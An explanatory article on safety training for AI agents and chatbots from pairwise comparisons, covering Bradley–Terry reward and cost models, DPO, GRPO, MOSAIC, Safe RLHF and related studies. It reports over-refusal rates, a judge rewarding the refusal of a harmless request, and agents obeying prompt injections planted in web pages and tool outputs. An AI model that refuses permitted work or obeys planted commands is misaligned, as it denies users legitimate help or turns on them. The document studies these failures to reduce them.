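# Training AI systems to be safe by comparing pairs of outcomes instead of labelling each one

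## How safety judgments become training signals

In safety training from comparisons, a judge, either a person or a language model, looks at two outcomes of the same task and picks the safer one. A training algorithm then uses many such choices to adjust the AI system. The judge doesn't have to declare either outcome safe or find the action that did the harm. Researchers developed most of the methods for chatbots, where an outcome is a single answer. They now also apply these methods to agents, which are language models that use tools such as file managers, mail programs and web browsers over many steps. An agent's outcome is a trajectory, the full record of what the agent saw, wrote and did in one attempt at the task.

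Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the statistical model behind most of these methods in 1952, for ranking items from paired contests. Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied it to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Nobody knew how to write down a reward for a simulated robot's backflip, so they showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long, asked which was better, and fitted a reward to the answers. Teaching the backflip this way took about an hour of human time. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the idea to OpenAI's GPT-3. Some forty contractors wrote example answers and ranked the system's own, and people preferred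 a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. That training put helpfulness ahead of safety, even where a request might be harmful. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, collected separate comparisons for harmlessness. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, had a language model compare whole agent trajectories, the sequences of steps an agent takes during a task.

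### One task, three kinds of judgment

Suppose three managers share a folder and ask an agent to tidy it and let the rest of their team find the project documents. The folder also holds a payroll spreadsheet and a letter from somebody's doctor. In trajectory A, the agent lists the files, sorts them by topic, puts the payroll spreadsheet next to the project budgets in a subfolder called Finance, and gives the whole team access to Finance. In trajectory B, it lists the files, opens the spreadsheet and the letter to find out what they are, leaves both in place, moves the project documents to a new subfolder, and gives the team access only to that subfolder.

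| Kind of judgment | Trajectory A | Trajectory B |
|---|---|---|
| Step-level label (one action at a time) | Listing and sorting: safe. Moving the spreadsheet: arguable. Giving access to Finance: unsafe. | Opening the letter and the spreadsheet: arguable. Everything else: safe. |
| Absolute label (one trajectory by itself) | Unsafe | Safe if the agent may read private files, unsafe if it may not |
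| Pairwise comparison (both together) | Less safe | Safer |

Comparing two outcomes is the least demanding task for the judge, who needs to know that showing salaries to a team is worse than reading a private letter, but not where acceptable conduct ends. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give comparisons more easily than scores in some domains, and their contractors took three to five seconds over each comparison. The contractors could also call two clips equally good or decline to compare them. Labellers can still disagree, however. Those who produced the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

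A pointwise judge sees one outcome at a time and gives it an absolute label, which requires a standard. Somebody has to decide, for example, whether an agent that tidies files may read them, and the judge then has to apply such decisions consistently to folders, payments and medical records. Dai and colleagues gave their annotators 14 categories of harm and had them mark an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any category. Both answers in a pair could be marked safe, or both unsafe. Sometimes the judge also needs facts that aren't in the record. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked labellers whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it took too much speculation about how people would use the output.

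Step-level labels demand the most from the judge, who has to trace the harm back to an action. In trajectory A, no salary reaches the team until the agent gives access to Finance, but the earlier move made the leak possible. *DreamGuard* (2026), which concerns a guard that watches agents as they run, places the start of the hazard at the earliest action that crosses the safety boundary by itself. In trajectory A, that action is granting access. Where reliable step labels did not already exist, a language model proposed them, two people reviewed them independently, and the research team settled disagreements. The team left records with too little evidence to place the boundary out of its timing measurements.

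*StepSafe* (2026) uses a finer scheme with three landmarks: the first visible sign of danger, the boundary, and the last action at which somebody could still prevent the harm. A monitor trained on these landmarks would let the agent keep sorting, ask the managers when the agent moves the spreadsheet, and stop it from opening Finance to the team. The public benchmarks have only one label per trajectory, so the labeller, again a language model, has to read the whole trajectory to place the landmarks.

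### From comparisons to scores

A choice between two trajectories is not yet a number, and training algorithms work on numbers. The Bradley–Terry model supplies them. It assigns each outcome a hidden score $s$ and makes the chance that a judge prefers A to B depend only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a predicted preference of 50%. A difference of 1 gives about 73%, a difference of 2 about 88%, and a difference of 5 more than 99%. Scores of 101 and 100 give the same 73% as scores of 1 and 0, so comparisons alone don't set a zero point on the scale. The formula also implies that a judge almost never makes a mistake when the scores are far apart. Christiano and colleagues thought this overestimated people, who make mistakes even when the answer is obvious. They therefore assumed a 10%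 chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted preference at 95%.

A reward model is a neural network that reads a task and an outcome and returns a score. To build one, researchers usually take a language model, give it a new last layer that outputs a single number, and adjust it until the Bradley–Terry formula makes the judges' recorded choices as likely as possible. For each pair, training drives down the loss

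$$-\ln \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $r_w$ is the score of the preferred outcome and $r_l$ the score of the rejected one. If the network puts the preferred outcome 1 point ahead, the loss is 0.31. If it puts it 1 point behind, the loss is 1.31, and the next adjustment moves the two scores further in the right direction. Ouyang and colleagues got more out of each labeller by asking for a ranking of four to nine answers at once, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs.

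A cost model works the same way with the sign reversed, so a higher number means a more unsafe outcome. Outcomes that score above the safety threshold count as unsafe. Dai and colleagues fitted their cost model to pairs in which the "winner" is the more harmful answer, together with safe-or-unsafe labels. When an outcome has many steps, the network can score each step and add up the scores. Christiano and colleagues did this for their clips, and Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, do it for the trajectories of simulated agents. A judgment on the whole record then yields an estimate for each action, even though no judge labelled individual actions.

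### From scores to behaviour

After the reward model is trained, the standard next step is reinforcement learning. The AI system produces outcomes, the reward model scores them, and training makes the system more likely to produce high-scoring ones. A penalty keeps the system close to a reference model, usually the version it started training from, because the scores are reliable only for outcomes like those the judges saw.

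Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from a known result about the penalised problem just described. If the penalty has strength $\beta$, the best possible model takes the reference model's probability for each output $y$, multiplies it by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, the result expresses the reward of an output as $\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$, where $\pi$ is the model's probability and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the task. Both outputs in a pair belong to the same task, so that term cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference, which leaves a loss on the model's own probabilities:

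$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the model now produces the preferred output $y_w$ twice as often as the reference model does and the rejected output $y_l$ half as often, the expression inside the brackets is 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14. This corresponds to a preference of only 53% for $y_w$, so training keeps raising the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. The updates are largest for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

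DPO in this form learns from a fixed stock of pairs. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, learns from rollouts, which are trajectories sampled from the model during training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics problems. The older algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used, proximal policy optimization, needs a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses an average instead. The model attempts the same task several times, a reward model or a judge scores each rollout, and rollout $i$ receives the advantage

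$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, and every piece of text the model wrote in that rollout gets the same number. Take four attempts at the folder task and reward each with the number of other attempts it beats in pairwise comparisons: 3, 2, 1 and 0. The mean is 1.5, the standard deviation 1.12, and the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts it, the advantage is "entirely about the relative value" of an output among its peers. The best of four leaks would get +1.34 as well.

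The same formula also works with absolute labels. If a pointwise judge gives 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, and labels two of the four rollouts safe, the safe ones get an advantage of +1 and the unsafe ones −1. If three are safe, they get +0.58 each and the unsafe one gets −1.73, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies differences in nearly uniform groups. If all four get the same label, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. The formula can also be adapted to step-level scores. *DeepSeekMath* includes a variant in which a model scores each reasoning step, and each piece of text is credited with the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. This variant did better than a single score at the end on the two mathematics benchmarks used for the comparison.

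### Calibrated safe behaviour

An agent that refuses every request will never leak a payroll file, but it will also be useless. Safety training therefore has to account for both harmful acts and refusals of harmless tasks, which are called over-refusals. Calibrated safe behaviour means acting when a task is acceptable and declining when it is not, with both kinds of error at intended rates across tasks.

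A model can do well on one rate and badly on the other. AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents, pairs each malicious task with a harmless one of similar complexity to measure both. Agarwal and colleagues ran Microsoft's Phi-4 on it before doing any training of their own, and the model refused 94% of the harmful tasks and 43% of the harmless ones. GPT-4o, set up as a plain tool-using agent with no special means of refusing, refused no tasks of either kind. Refusal rates also miss harm that an agent does while carrying out a harmless request, as happened in trajectory A with the managers' request. Which rates to aim for is up to the people who deploy the agent, and a hospital and a photo-sorting service could reasonably choose differently.

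Calibration can also refer to the accuracy of stated probabilities. A forecaster is calibrated in this sense if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. An agent could have one kind of calibration without the other. It might correctly estimate a 30% chance that a file is private and share it anyway, or it might handle every file properly but be very bad at estimating the risk.

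### Four views of what the judge must supply

Researchers disagree about how much information training needs from the judge. Agarwal and colleagues treat comparisons as sufficient, and their method, MOSAIC, uses no ground-truth safety labels in the reward. Dai and colleagues and Li and colleagues add safe-or-unsafe labels to the comparisons, so that the cost model also learns which side of the threshold an outcome falls on. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues for scoring each outcome against a fixed standard, using a cost model trained directly on harmful and harmless labels, without pairs. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SafeBranch*, argue for comparing pairs that share the same history up to the action that determines whether the trajectory ends safely.

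## The case for comparisons alone

Suppose an agent opens a web page with a planted command that tells it to log in to another site. In one attempt, the agent refuses at once. In another, it follows the command but stops at the password box. Nothing leaks either way, so a judge who labels one attempt at a time could give both the same label. A judge who sees them side by side can tell that the early refusal is safer. Agarwal and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, designed MOSAIC around cases like this. In their plain-language summary for ICML 2026, the machine-learning conference that published the work, they argue for having the judge compare attempts because a single score loses information about when an agent went wrong, while a comparison keeps it. Comparisons also save developers work, because nobody has to label attempts or define a scale of danger before training starts.

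### How MOSAIC works

At each step, the agent writes a plan. It may then write a safety check, which considers possible harm, whether the action can be undone, changes in permissions, and anything suspicious in the last tool's output. Finally, it calls a tool, gives a final answer, or refuses. To refuse, it calls a special tool with a written reason, which ends the run. Training can make refusing more or less likely, just like any other action. The safety check is optional at each step, so the agent also learns when to write one.

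The training tasks come from Agent-SafetyBench, a set of about 2,000 tasks in 349 simulated environments. Some are harmful, some are harmless, and some can be done either safely or unsafely. The model makes four attempts at each task, with at most 20 turns per attempt. A judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, then compares every pair, which makes six comparisons. It reads the whole trajectory, including the plans and safety checks. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, so each rollout ends up with between 0 and 3 points. The full reward has two more terms:

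$$R = r_{\text{align}} + r_{\text{fmt}} - p_{\text{len}}$$

Here $r_{\text{align}}$ is the number of points from the judge, and $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is a bonus of up to 2 points for output that a program can read correctly. The penalty $p_{\text{len}}$ applies to turns longer than 400 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). It subtracts $(L-400)/400$ points from a turn of $L$ tokens, so a turn of 600 tokens loses half a point, the same amount a tie earns. GRPO then turns the four totals into advantages and updates the model only on the text it wrote, not on what the tools returned.

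### Four attempts at a harmless request

Agarwal and colleagues print one group of rollouts in full. The user wants a summary of recent research on the sound frequencies used in therapy, and the agent has tools for listing and reading files, among others. Its four attempts went as follows:

- **Refusal:** the agent decides that summarising medical research takes professional expertise, and refuses.
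- **General answer:** without opening a file, it writes that frequencies such as 432 Hz and 528 Hz are used for relaxation, and recommends seeing a professional.
- **Frequency list:** also from memory, it matches frequency ranges to sleep, meditation and relaxation.
- **File search:** it lists the files, finds a research paper on the subject, reads it and summarises it.

The table gives the judge's verdicts and the resulting rewards. The advantages in the last column follow from the GRPO formula if all four attempts earn the same format bonus and none is too long.

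| Attempt | Against refusal | Against general answer | Against frequency list | Against file search | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | win | win | loss | 2 | +0.63 |
| General answer | loss | – | tie | tie | 1 | −0.63 |
| Frequency list | loss | tie | – | loss | 0.5 | −1.26 |
| File search | win | tie | win | – | 2.5 | +1.26 |

The mean reward is 1.5, as it is in every group of four, and the standard deviation is 0.79. Training therefore pushes the model most strongly towards looking for the file, which is the best action here. No human had to write down that reading the file was better than answering from memory.

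The judge's verdicts are inconsistent, however. The file search beat the refusal and the refusal beat the general answer, but the general answer tied with the file search. In a Bradley–Terry model, the two wins would score the file search well above the general answer, while the tie would give them equal scores. No set of hidden scores makes all three verdicts the most likely outcomes. MOSAIC can still use the verdicts because it adds up wins without fitting scores, but for the same reason it doesn't detect contradictions.

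The refusal is a bigger problem. The request is harmless, and under the judge's instructions an agent should not refuse harmless tasks, yet the refusal beat two of the three answers. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the judge treated the answers from memory as possible misinformation and chose a refusal over an unverified claim. The refusal's advantage of +0.63 makes the agent more likely to refuse similar requests. If the refusal had lost those two debatable comparisons, its advantage would have been −1.60, and training would have pushed strongly against over-refusal.

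The other reward terms can also change which attempt ranks best. If the file search had earned no format bonus and the other attempts had earned the full 2 points, the file search would have scored 2.5 and the others 4, 3 and 2.5, making the refusal the best of the group.

### Results on both kinds of error

Agarwal and colleagues report detailed results for three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and Microsoft's Phi-4. The ICML abstract lists a fourth, the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. The researchers tested the models on tasks and tools that differ from those in training. The refusal rates in the table come from AgentHarm, which pairs harmful tasks with harmless ones. The other columns come from Agent Security Bench, which plants commands either in the user's prompt (direct injection) or in what a tool returns (indirect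 injection). All figures are percentages, before and after training.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Direct injections obeyed | Indirect injections obeyed | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 → 87 | 13 → 15 | 55 → 42 | 40 → 33 | 90 → 84 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86 → 89 | 13 → 23 | 46 → 29 | 46 → 43 | 44 → 85 |
| Phi-4 | 94 → 88 | 43 → 19 | 19 → 28 | 28 → 39 | 78 → 91 |

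Qwen2.5 is the clearest success. It refused 13 more harmful tasks in every hundred and only 2 more harmless ones, and its average harm score on the harmful tasks fell from 0.18 to 0.09. But it completed fewer of the harmless tasks on Agent Security Bench.

Phi-4 was far too cautious at first, and training cut its refusals of harmless tasks by more than half. It also became less safe on every measure in the table. It refused fewer harmful tasks and followed more planted commands of both kinds, and its harm score rose from 0.06 to 0.09. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a recovery of usefulness with small safety regressions. A photo-sorting service would probably accept that trade, but a hospital might prefer the original Phi-4.

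Qwen3's results are harder to interpret. After training, it completed nearly twice as many harmless tasks on Agent Security Bench, but the judge's comparisons may not be the main reason. Agarwal and colleagues describe the model before training as stuck in endless reasoning loops, and its output on AgentHarm's harmless tasks fell from about 1,170 tokens per turn to 262. The length penalty alone could account for much of that change. Qwen3 also seems to have got slightly worse at telling harmful tasks from harmless ones. The gap between its refusal rates on the two shrank from 73 points to 66, because it refused 3 more harmful tasks per hundred and 10 more harmless ones. The same gap grew from 61 points to 72 for Qwen2.5 and from 51 to 69 for Phi-4.

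The best evidence for comparisons in these results is that the three models ended up with similar refusal rates. Before training, they refused between 13% and 43% of harmless tasks and between 74% and 94% of harmful ones. Afterwards, they refused 15% to 23% of harmless tasks and 87% to 89% of harmful ones. A reward with no fixed zero made a compliant model refuse more often and an overcautious model refuse less often.

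But some of this may be due to MOSAIC's prompt and refusal tool. Agarwal and colleagues gave both to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without training either model. Refusals of harmful tasks rose from zero to 92% for GPT-4o and 91% for GPT-5, while refusals of harmless tasks rose from zero to 19% and 24%. These results were close to those of the trained models. For the smaller models, which already refused many tasks before training, the comparisons probably achieved something that instructions alone had not.

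The safety check also helps, though not in every model. When Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 without a separate check, it refused 59% of harmful tasks instead of 87% and obeyed direct injections more often, but it obeyed 24% of indirect injections instead of 33%. After the full training, Qwen2.5 wrote a safety check on 72% of its turns on AgentHarm, and Phi-4 on 30.5%. Qwen3 wrote one on 0.1% of turns and still refused 89% of the harmful tasks, so any safety reasoning it did must have been in its ordinary plans.

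PrivacyLens, a benchmark of 493 privacy-sensitive situations, tests for harm that refusal rates don't measure, such as the payroll leak in the folder example. Qwen2.5 leaked private information in 32% of runs before training and 26% after, and became slightly more helpful. Phi-4's leaks fell from 38% to 32%, but so did its helpfulness, from 0.87 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Agarwal and colleagues took refusals and helpfulness into account, Phi-4's leakage hardly changed, going from 0.42 to 0.41, so most of its improvement on privacy may have come from doing less.

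### Pairwise against pointwise reward

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the comparisons themselves mattered by training Qwen2.5 again with a pointwise judge, which labelled each trajectory appropriate or inappropriate.

| Measure for Qwen2.5-7B | Pointwise reward | Pairwise reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks refused | 79% | 87% |
| Harmless tasks refused | 10% | 15% |
| Harm score on harmful tasks | 0.14 | 0.09 |
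| Quality of work on harmless tasks it accepted | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Direct injections obeyed | 51% | 42% |
| Indirect injections obeyed | 44% | 33% |
| Harmless tasks completed on Agent Security Bench | 89% | 84% |

The pairwise version was safer on every measure of harm, and it did better work on the harmless AgentHarm tasks that it accepted. However, it refused more harmless tasks and completed fewer of them. The gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless tasks was 72 points, against 69 for the pointwise version, so much of the difference in refusals looks like a general shift towards refusing. That shift is a weaker explanation for the injection results, where 11 fewer indirect attacks per hundred succeeded.

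Agarwal and colleagues' test doesn't establish their conclusion that pairwise rewards are essential, because their pairwise reward was both relative and finer than the pointwise one. With four rollouts, summed wins can take seven values, from 0 to 3 in half-point steps, whereas the pointwise judge had only two labels. A two-way label can't separate an early refusal from a late one if both count as appropriate, and it gives GRPO no training signal when all four rollouts get the same label. A pointwise judge with a ten-point scale could give an immediate refusal a 9 and a last-minute stop a 4. They didn't try such a scale, so their result shows only that comparisons beat a very coarse label.

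Work outside safety suggests that finer scores can work less well than comparisons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes GRPO training for the general quality of a language model's answers, found that pairwise verdicts worked better than pointwise scores. The pointwise scores in each group of answers covered only about a quarter of the available range. GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation, which widens a narrow range but also magnifies the judge's errors. However, the Beam judge compared each answer with the same reference answer rather than with the other answers, using a rubric of nine attributes and five possible verdicts. The result therefore supports comparison as a format, but provides little evidence about whether a judge can do without a standard.

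*Pref-GRPO* (2025), on image generation, comes closer to isolating the effect of a relative reward, because it kept the same absolute scoring model and changed only how the scores were used. When training maximised the scores directly, the pictures drifted towards a dark style that the scoring model overrated. The drift was much weaker when each picture was rewarded for the share of others in its group that it outscored. One likely reason is that a win rate does not depend on the margin, so a picture that scores far too high gets no more than one that wins narrowly. An agent trained for safety could benefit in the same way if its judge sometimes gave wildly inflated scores. The finding also means that a developer can combine a relative reward with an absolute judge.

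Comparisons also take more compute. Four rollouts need six comparisons, but 16 need 120, and the judge reads two trajectories for each one. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also rewarded each output by its win rate within the group, and training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as with a pointwise one on the same hardware. MOSAIC's groups of four keep the number of comparisons low, but each rollout is compared with only three others.

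### The standard in the judge's prompt

Agarwal and colleagues say that their judge needs only a minimal prompt, not brittle handwritten rubrics. The prompt is short, but it contains three rules. The agent should refuse a harmful task straight away and may not even try to complete it safely. It should not refuse a harmless task, even when tool errors make the task impossible. In borderline cases, the judge should prefer helpful completion and not assume harm unless it is clear and explicit.

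This is a small rubric that determines when a refusal should win or lose. To apply it, the judge must first decide whether the task is harmful, which is an absolute judgment about the task. The rules also cover doubtful cases, which means deciding how much over-refusal to accept. The comparison only adds finer distinctions, such as favouring reading the file over answering from memory. The shared rules may be why three quite different models moved towards the same rates. The pointwise judge had the same three rules, so the test against it couldn't show what comparisons would achieve without them.

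Even so, writing three sentences of instruction takes much less work than labelling thousands of trajectories, and developers can change the instructions in a minute. MOSAIC shows that comparisons can work without labels on individual trajectories, but it is still an open question whether they can work without any statement of what counts as acceptable.

In one training run that Agarwal and colleagues examined, the judge also showed a bias unrelated to safety, picking the trajectory it was shown first in about 60% of comparisons. They randomise the order, so the bias favours no type of behaviour on average. But a group has only six comparisons, so an unlucky order could still decide which of two similar attempts gets the higher reward. Beam dealt with the same problem by keeping the order fixed for each prompt. Every answer in a group was then compared with the reference answer from the same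 position, so the bias cancelled within the group.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of the judge's comparisons with a consistent ordering rose steadily during training for all the models. They take this as a sign that the judge is settling on a stable boundary between safe and unsafe. But consistency doesn't show that the judge was right, since a judge that always preferred the wrong attempt would also be consistent. Telling whether a model has learned to behave safely or to repeat the same mistake would require an independent check, such as people's verdicts on the same pairs.

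When the judge calls many pairs equal, the other parts of the reward gain influence. If all six comparisons are ties, every rollout gets 1.5 points from the judge, and only format and length can separate them. If three rollouts stay within the length limit and the fourth has one turn of 440 tokens, the fourth gets a penalty of 0.1. After GRPO divides by the small standard deviation, that rollout has an advantage of −1.73, the same advantage that one unsafe rollout would get alongside three safe ones under a pointwise judge.

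### Safety hidden in other preferences

MOSAIC's judge is told to look for safety. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) instead studies comparisons by people with various other goals. One person might prefer fast driving and another slow driving, but neither wants to crash. If everyone shares the same sense of danger, it should be possible to extract it from their comparisons, even though nobody was asked specifically about safety.

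Lin and Brown model each person's reward for an action as a personal part plus a shared part. The shared part is $-K$ for an unsafe action and 0 for any other. They prove that safety always comes through if the penalty is large enough:

$$K > 2L \max |r_{\text{user}}|$$

where $L$ is the number of steps and $r_{\text{user}}$ is the personal reward for one step. Take trajectories of 100 steps with personal rewards between −1 and +1. The most satisfying trajectory possible earns +100 and the least satisfying −100, a difference of 200. If one unsafe action costs more than 200, nobody will ever prefer an unsafe trajectory to a safe one, however much they like everything else about it. Everyone then agrees on every pair of one safe and one unsafe trajectory. With unlimited data, a single Bradley–Terry reward model will score every safe trajectory above every unsafe one.

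The proof uses an older result that such a model, when it learns from a mixed crowd, ranks trajectories by their Borda count. A trajectory's Borda count is the average share of other trajectories that it beats. MOSAIC's summed wins are the same count, taken over a group of four. Lin and Brown's theorem therefore also shows that adding up wins is enough if the judge never lets usefulness outweigh a safety violation.

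Real people rarely meet that condition. Many drivers break the speed limit to save ten minutes, and would prefer a slightly risky trip to a safe one that never reaches its destination. The theorem covers only dangers that everyone puts avoiding above everything else, which is plausible for a crash but not for a privacy setting that some people care about and others ignore.

A second theorem shows what else the reward model picks up. If one group of users supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the model adopts that group's ranking of everything, including its personal tastes. The required share is

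$$p > \frac{|T|-1}{N+|T|}$$

where $|T|$ is the number of trajectories. To find $N$, take every pair on which users disagree, count how many other trajectories the dominant group ranks between the two, and use the smallest count. With 101 trajectories and an $N$ of 50, a group with more than about 66% of the data dictates the whole order. If the group ranks some disputed pair next to each other, $N$ is 0 and the guarantee starts only at 99%. Anyone who then adds this learned reward to the reward for a new task brings in the majority's tastes together with the shared sense of danger.

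Lin and Brown's solution is to learn behaviours instead of one overall reward. A neural network sorts the comparisons by the kind of user who seems to have made them, and learns a skill, or way of acting, for each kind. Because all users avoid the same dangers, the skills should be safe. A second controller then learns to switch between them to earn the reward for a new task, without a safety signal. Lin and Brown tested the method in six simulated control environments, with tasks such as steering a ball around hazards or running under a speed limit. In the table, a reward of 1 equals that of a method given the true safety penalty, and a cost of 1 equals that of a system trained on the task reward alone.

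| Method | What it learns safety from | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | nothing | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Learned reward added to task reward | mixed comparisons | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills, first version | mixed comparisons | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Skills, second version | mixed comparisons | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Safety-only comparisons | comparisons about safety alone | 1.04 | 0.01 |

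Every method that used comparisons removed at least 95% of the cost. Asking about safety alone worked about as well as knowing the true penalty (last row), which may be the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to rely on comparisons. When one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, the average reward and cost of the skill-based method changed by less than 0.02, while the simple sum of rewards got worse by at least 0.1.

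These results tell us more about the mathematics than about people. Lin and Brown generated the comparisons with a program that contained the true penalty, so somebody had already defined which actions were unsafe. When they flipped some of the answers at random, safety got worse but task performance held up. This is worrying because real labellers often disagree, and a developer who watched only task performance would miss the damage. In a small text test with one query, three categories of response and two simulated users, the method eliminated harmful choices, but the task reward fell from 0.95 to 0.75.

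### Comparisons made by sorting recordings

Comparisons can also make an existing system safer. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) started with policies, the parts of a system that choose each action, for simulated robots and vehicles. These policies had learned to score highly without regard for safety. *PREFINE* then trained them further on 100 recorded trajectories with low levels of safety violations, such as speeding, and 20 with high levels. It used only 20 of the second kind because unsafe data is hard to collect in real settings such as driving.

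DPO needs two actions for the same state, but the recordings rarely contain exactly the same state twice. PREFINE takes the missing action from the current policy. For each state in a low-cost recording, it treats the recorded action as preferred and the policy's own choice as rejected. For a high-cost recording, it does the reverse. A second term in the loss trains the policy to imitate the low-cost recordings, so that it can still do the task.

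Nobody checks these pairs, and many of them are wrong. PREFINE may mark the policy's own choice as rejected even when it is safe. Verma and colleagues measured how often the labels in a pair were contradictory. During training, the rate fell from about 70% to about 62% on a running task called HalfCheetah, and from about 54% to 38% on another called Walker. The method relies on the labels being right on average over a whole trajectory, and on the imitation term to limit the damage from errors.

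The method worked surprisingly well for such noisy data. The original policies exceeded the cost limit on all 12 tasks, by factors of roughly 2 to 10. After training, they exceeded it only on CarCircle, where the cost was 1.23 times the limit. Only imitating the low-cost recordings left six tasks above the limit, so the contrast with a rejected action helped. Learning from comparisons without the imitation term left five above it.

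The loss in performance varied a lot between tasks. On AntVelocity, the policy kept its full reward of 0.93 while its unsafe behavior fell from 8.04 times the limit to 0.13 times. On BallRun, the reward dropped from 0.95 to 0.41. When Verma and colleagues removed the imitation term from PREFINE itself, the policy became even safer but soon lost much of its ability to do the task. This is a robot's equivalent of over-refusal, and the safety comparisons did not penalize it.

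Verma and colleagues motivate their method by observing that people find it easier to say which of two drives was safer than to rate one drive 7.3 out of 10. But their experiments used no human comparisons. They added up the cost of each recording, put those below a fixed limit in the low-cost set, and chose the high-cost ones from the rest. Every preference in the training data was therefore derived from an absolute label. A developer who had only people's comparisons, and no count of violations, would still have to decide where to divide the recordings.

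## The case for adding absolute labels to comparisons

A ranking of a hundred trajectories from safest to most dangerous doesn't show how many are acceptable, which could be all of them or none. A developer who wants to keep harm below a limit, and not just reduce it, needs to know where in the ranking the unsafe trajectories begin. Safe RLHF, a method developed by Dai and colleagues at Peking University, uses comparisons to order answers by harmfulness and safe-or-unsafe labels to set the scale's zero point, which separates safe answers from unsafe ones.

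Crowdworkers ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, because the two can conflict. If somebody asks a chatbot how to become a serial killer, a full answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer. The helpfulness rankings were used to train a separate reward model.

### A label as one more comparison

For each pair of answers, the cost model's training drives down a loss with three terms:

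$$-\ln \sigma(C_w - C_l)\; -\; \ln \sigma(s_w C_w)\; -\; \ln \sigma(s_l C_l)$$

Here $C_w$ is the cost of the more harmful answer and $C_l$ the cost of the less harmful one. The sign $s$ is +1 for an answer labelled "harmful" and −1 for one labelled "harmless". The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Each of the other terms depends on only one answer, and is small when a harmful answer has a positive cost or a harmless answer has a negative cost.

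Adding labels distinguishes between sets of costs that have the same comparison term. In the folder example, trajectory A leaked the payroll file, and trajectory B only read it. Suppose the judge labels A unsafe and B safe, and the cost model gives them costs of 4 and 3. The order is right, so the comparison term is only 0.31, but a safe trajectory should have a cost below zero, so B's label adds 3.05. With costs of 0.5 and −0.5, the comparison term is still 0.31, but the two labels together add only 0.95.

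Dai and colleagues show that the label terms follow from the same Bradley–Terry model as the comparison. They use a hypothetical answer $y_0$ that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. Nobody has to write this answer or know what it would look like. Labelling another answer $y$ unsafe amounts to judging it more harmful than $y_0$, which has probability $\sigma(C(y) - 0) = \sigma(C(y))$ under the model. An answer with a cost of 2 therefore has an 88% chance of being labelled unsafe.

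In principle, the absolute labels have to cover many different tasks. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the zero point could shift by a different amount for each prompt without changing any comparison. A few labels on one subject can set the zero point for other subjects only as far as the cost model generalises.

Covering a group of answers takes fewer labels than comparisons. Dai and colleagues collected three to six answers per prompt, and six answers need six labels but form 15 pairs. In practice, developers have not used this to collect fewer labels. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a larger dataset from the same university, has safety labels for 265,000 question–answer pairs but only 166,800 comparisons. Dai and colleagues also labelled every answer they compared, so their results don't show how few labels would have been enough.

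On test data, the cost models correctly identified the more harmful answer in 74% to 76% of pairs and gave 85% to 96% of answers a cost with the correct sign. Comparisons and labels can conflict, because when both answers are harmless, the comparison still pushes one answer's cost up while its label pushes it down.

### Training against a limit on cost

Dai and colleagues first formulated the goal as a cost of zero or less for every answer. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for all the answers a model might give, they limited the average cost instead:

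$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R(y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(y)] + d \le 0$$

$R$ is the reward for helpfulness and $d$ is a safety margin. Training ran for three rounds, with $d$ set to 0 in the first and 3 in the others, so the average cost in the later rounds had to be −3 or lower.

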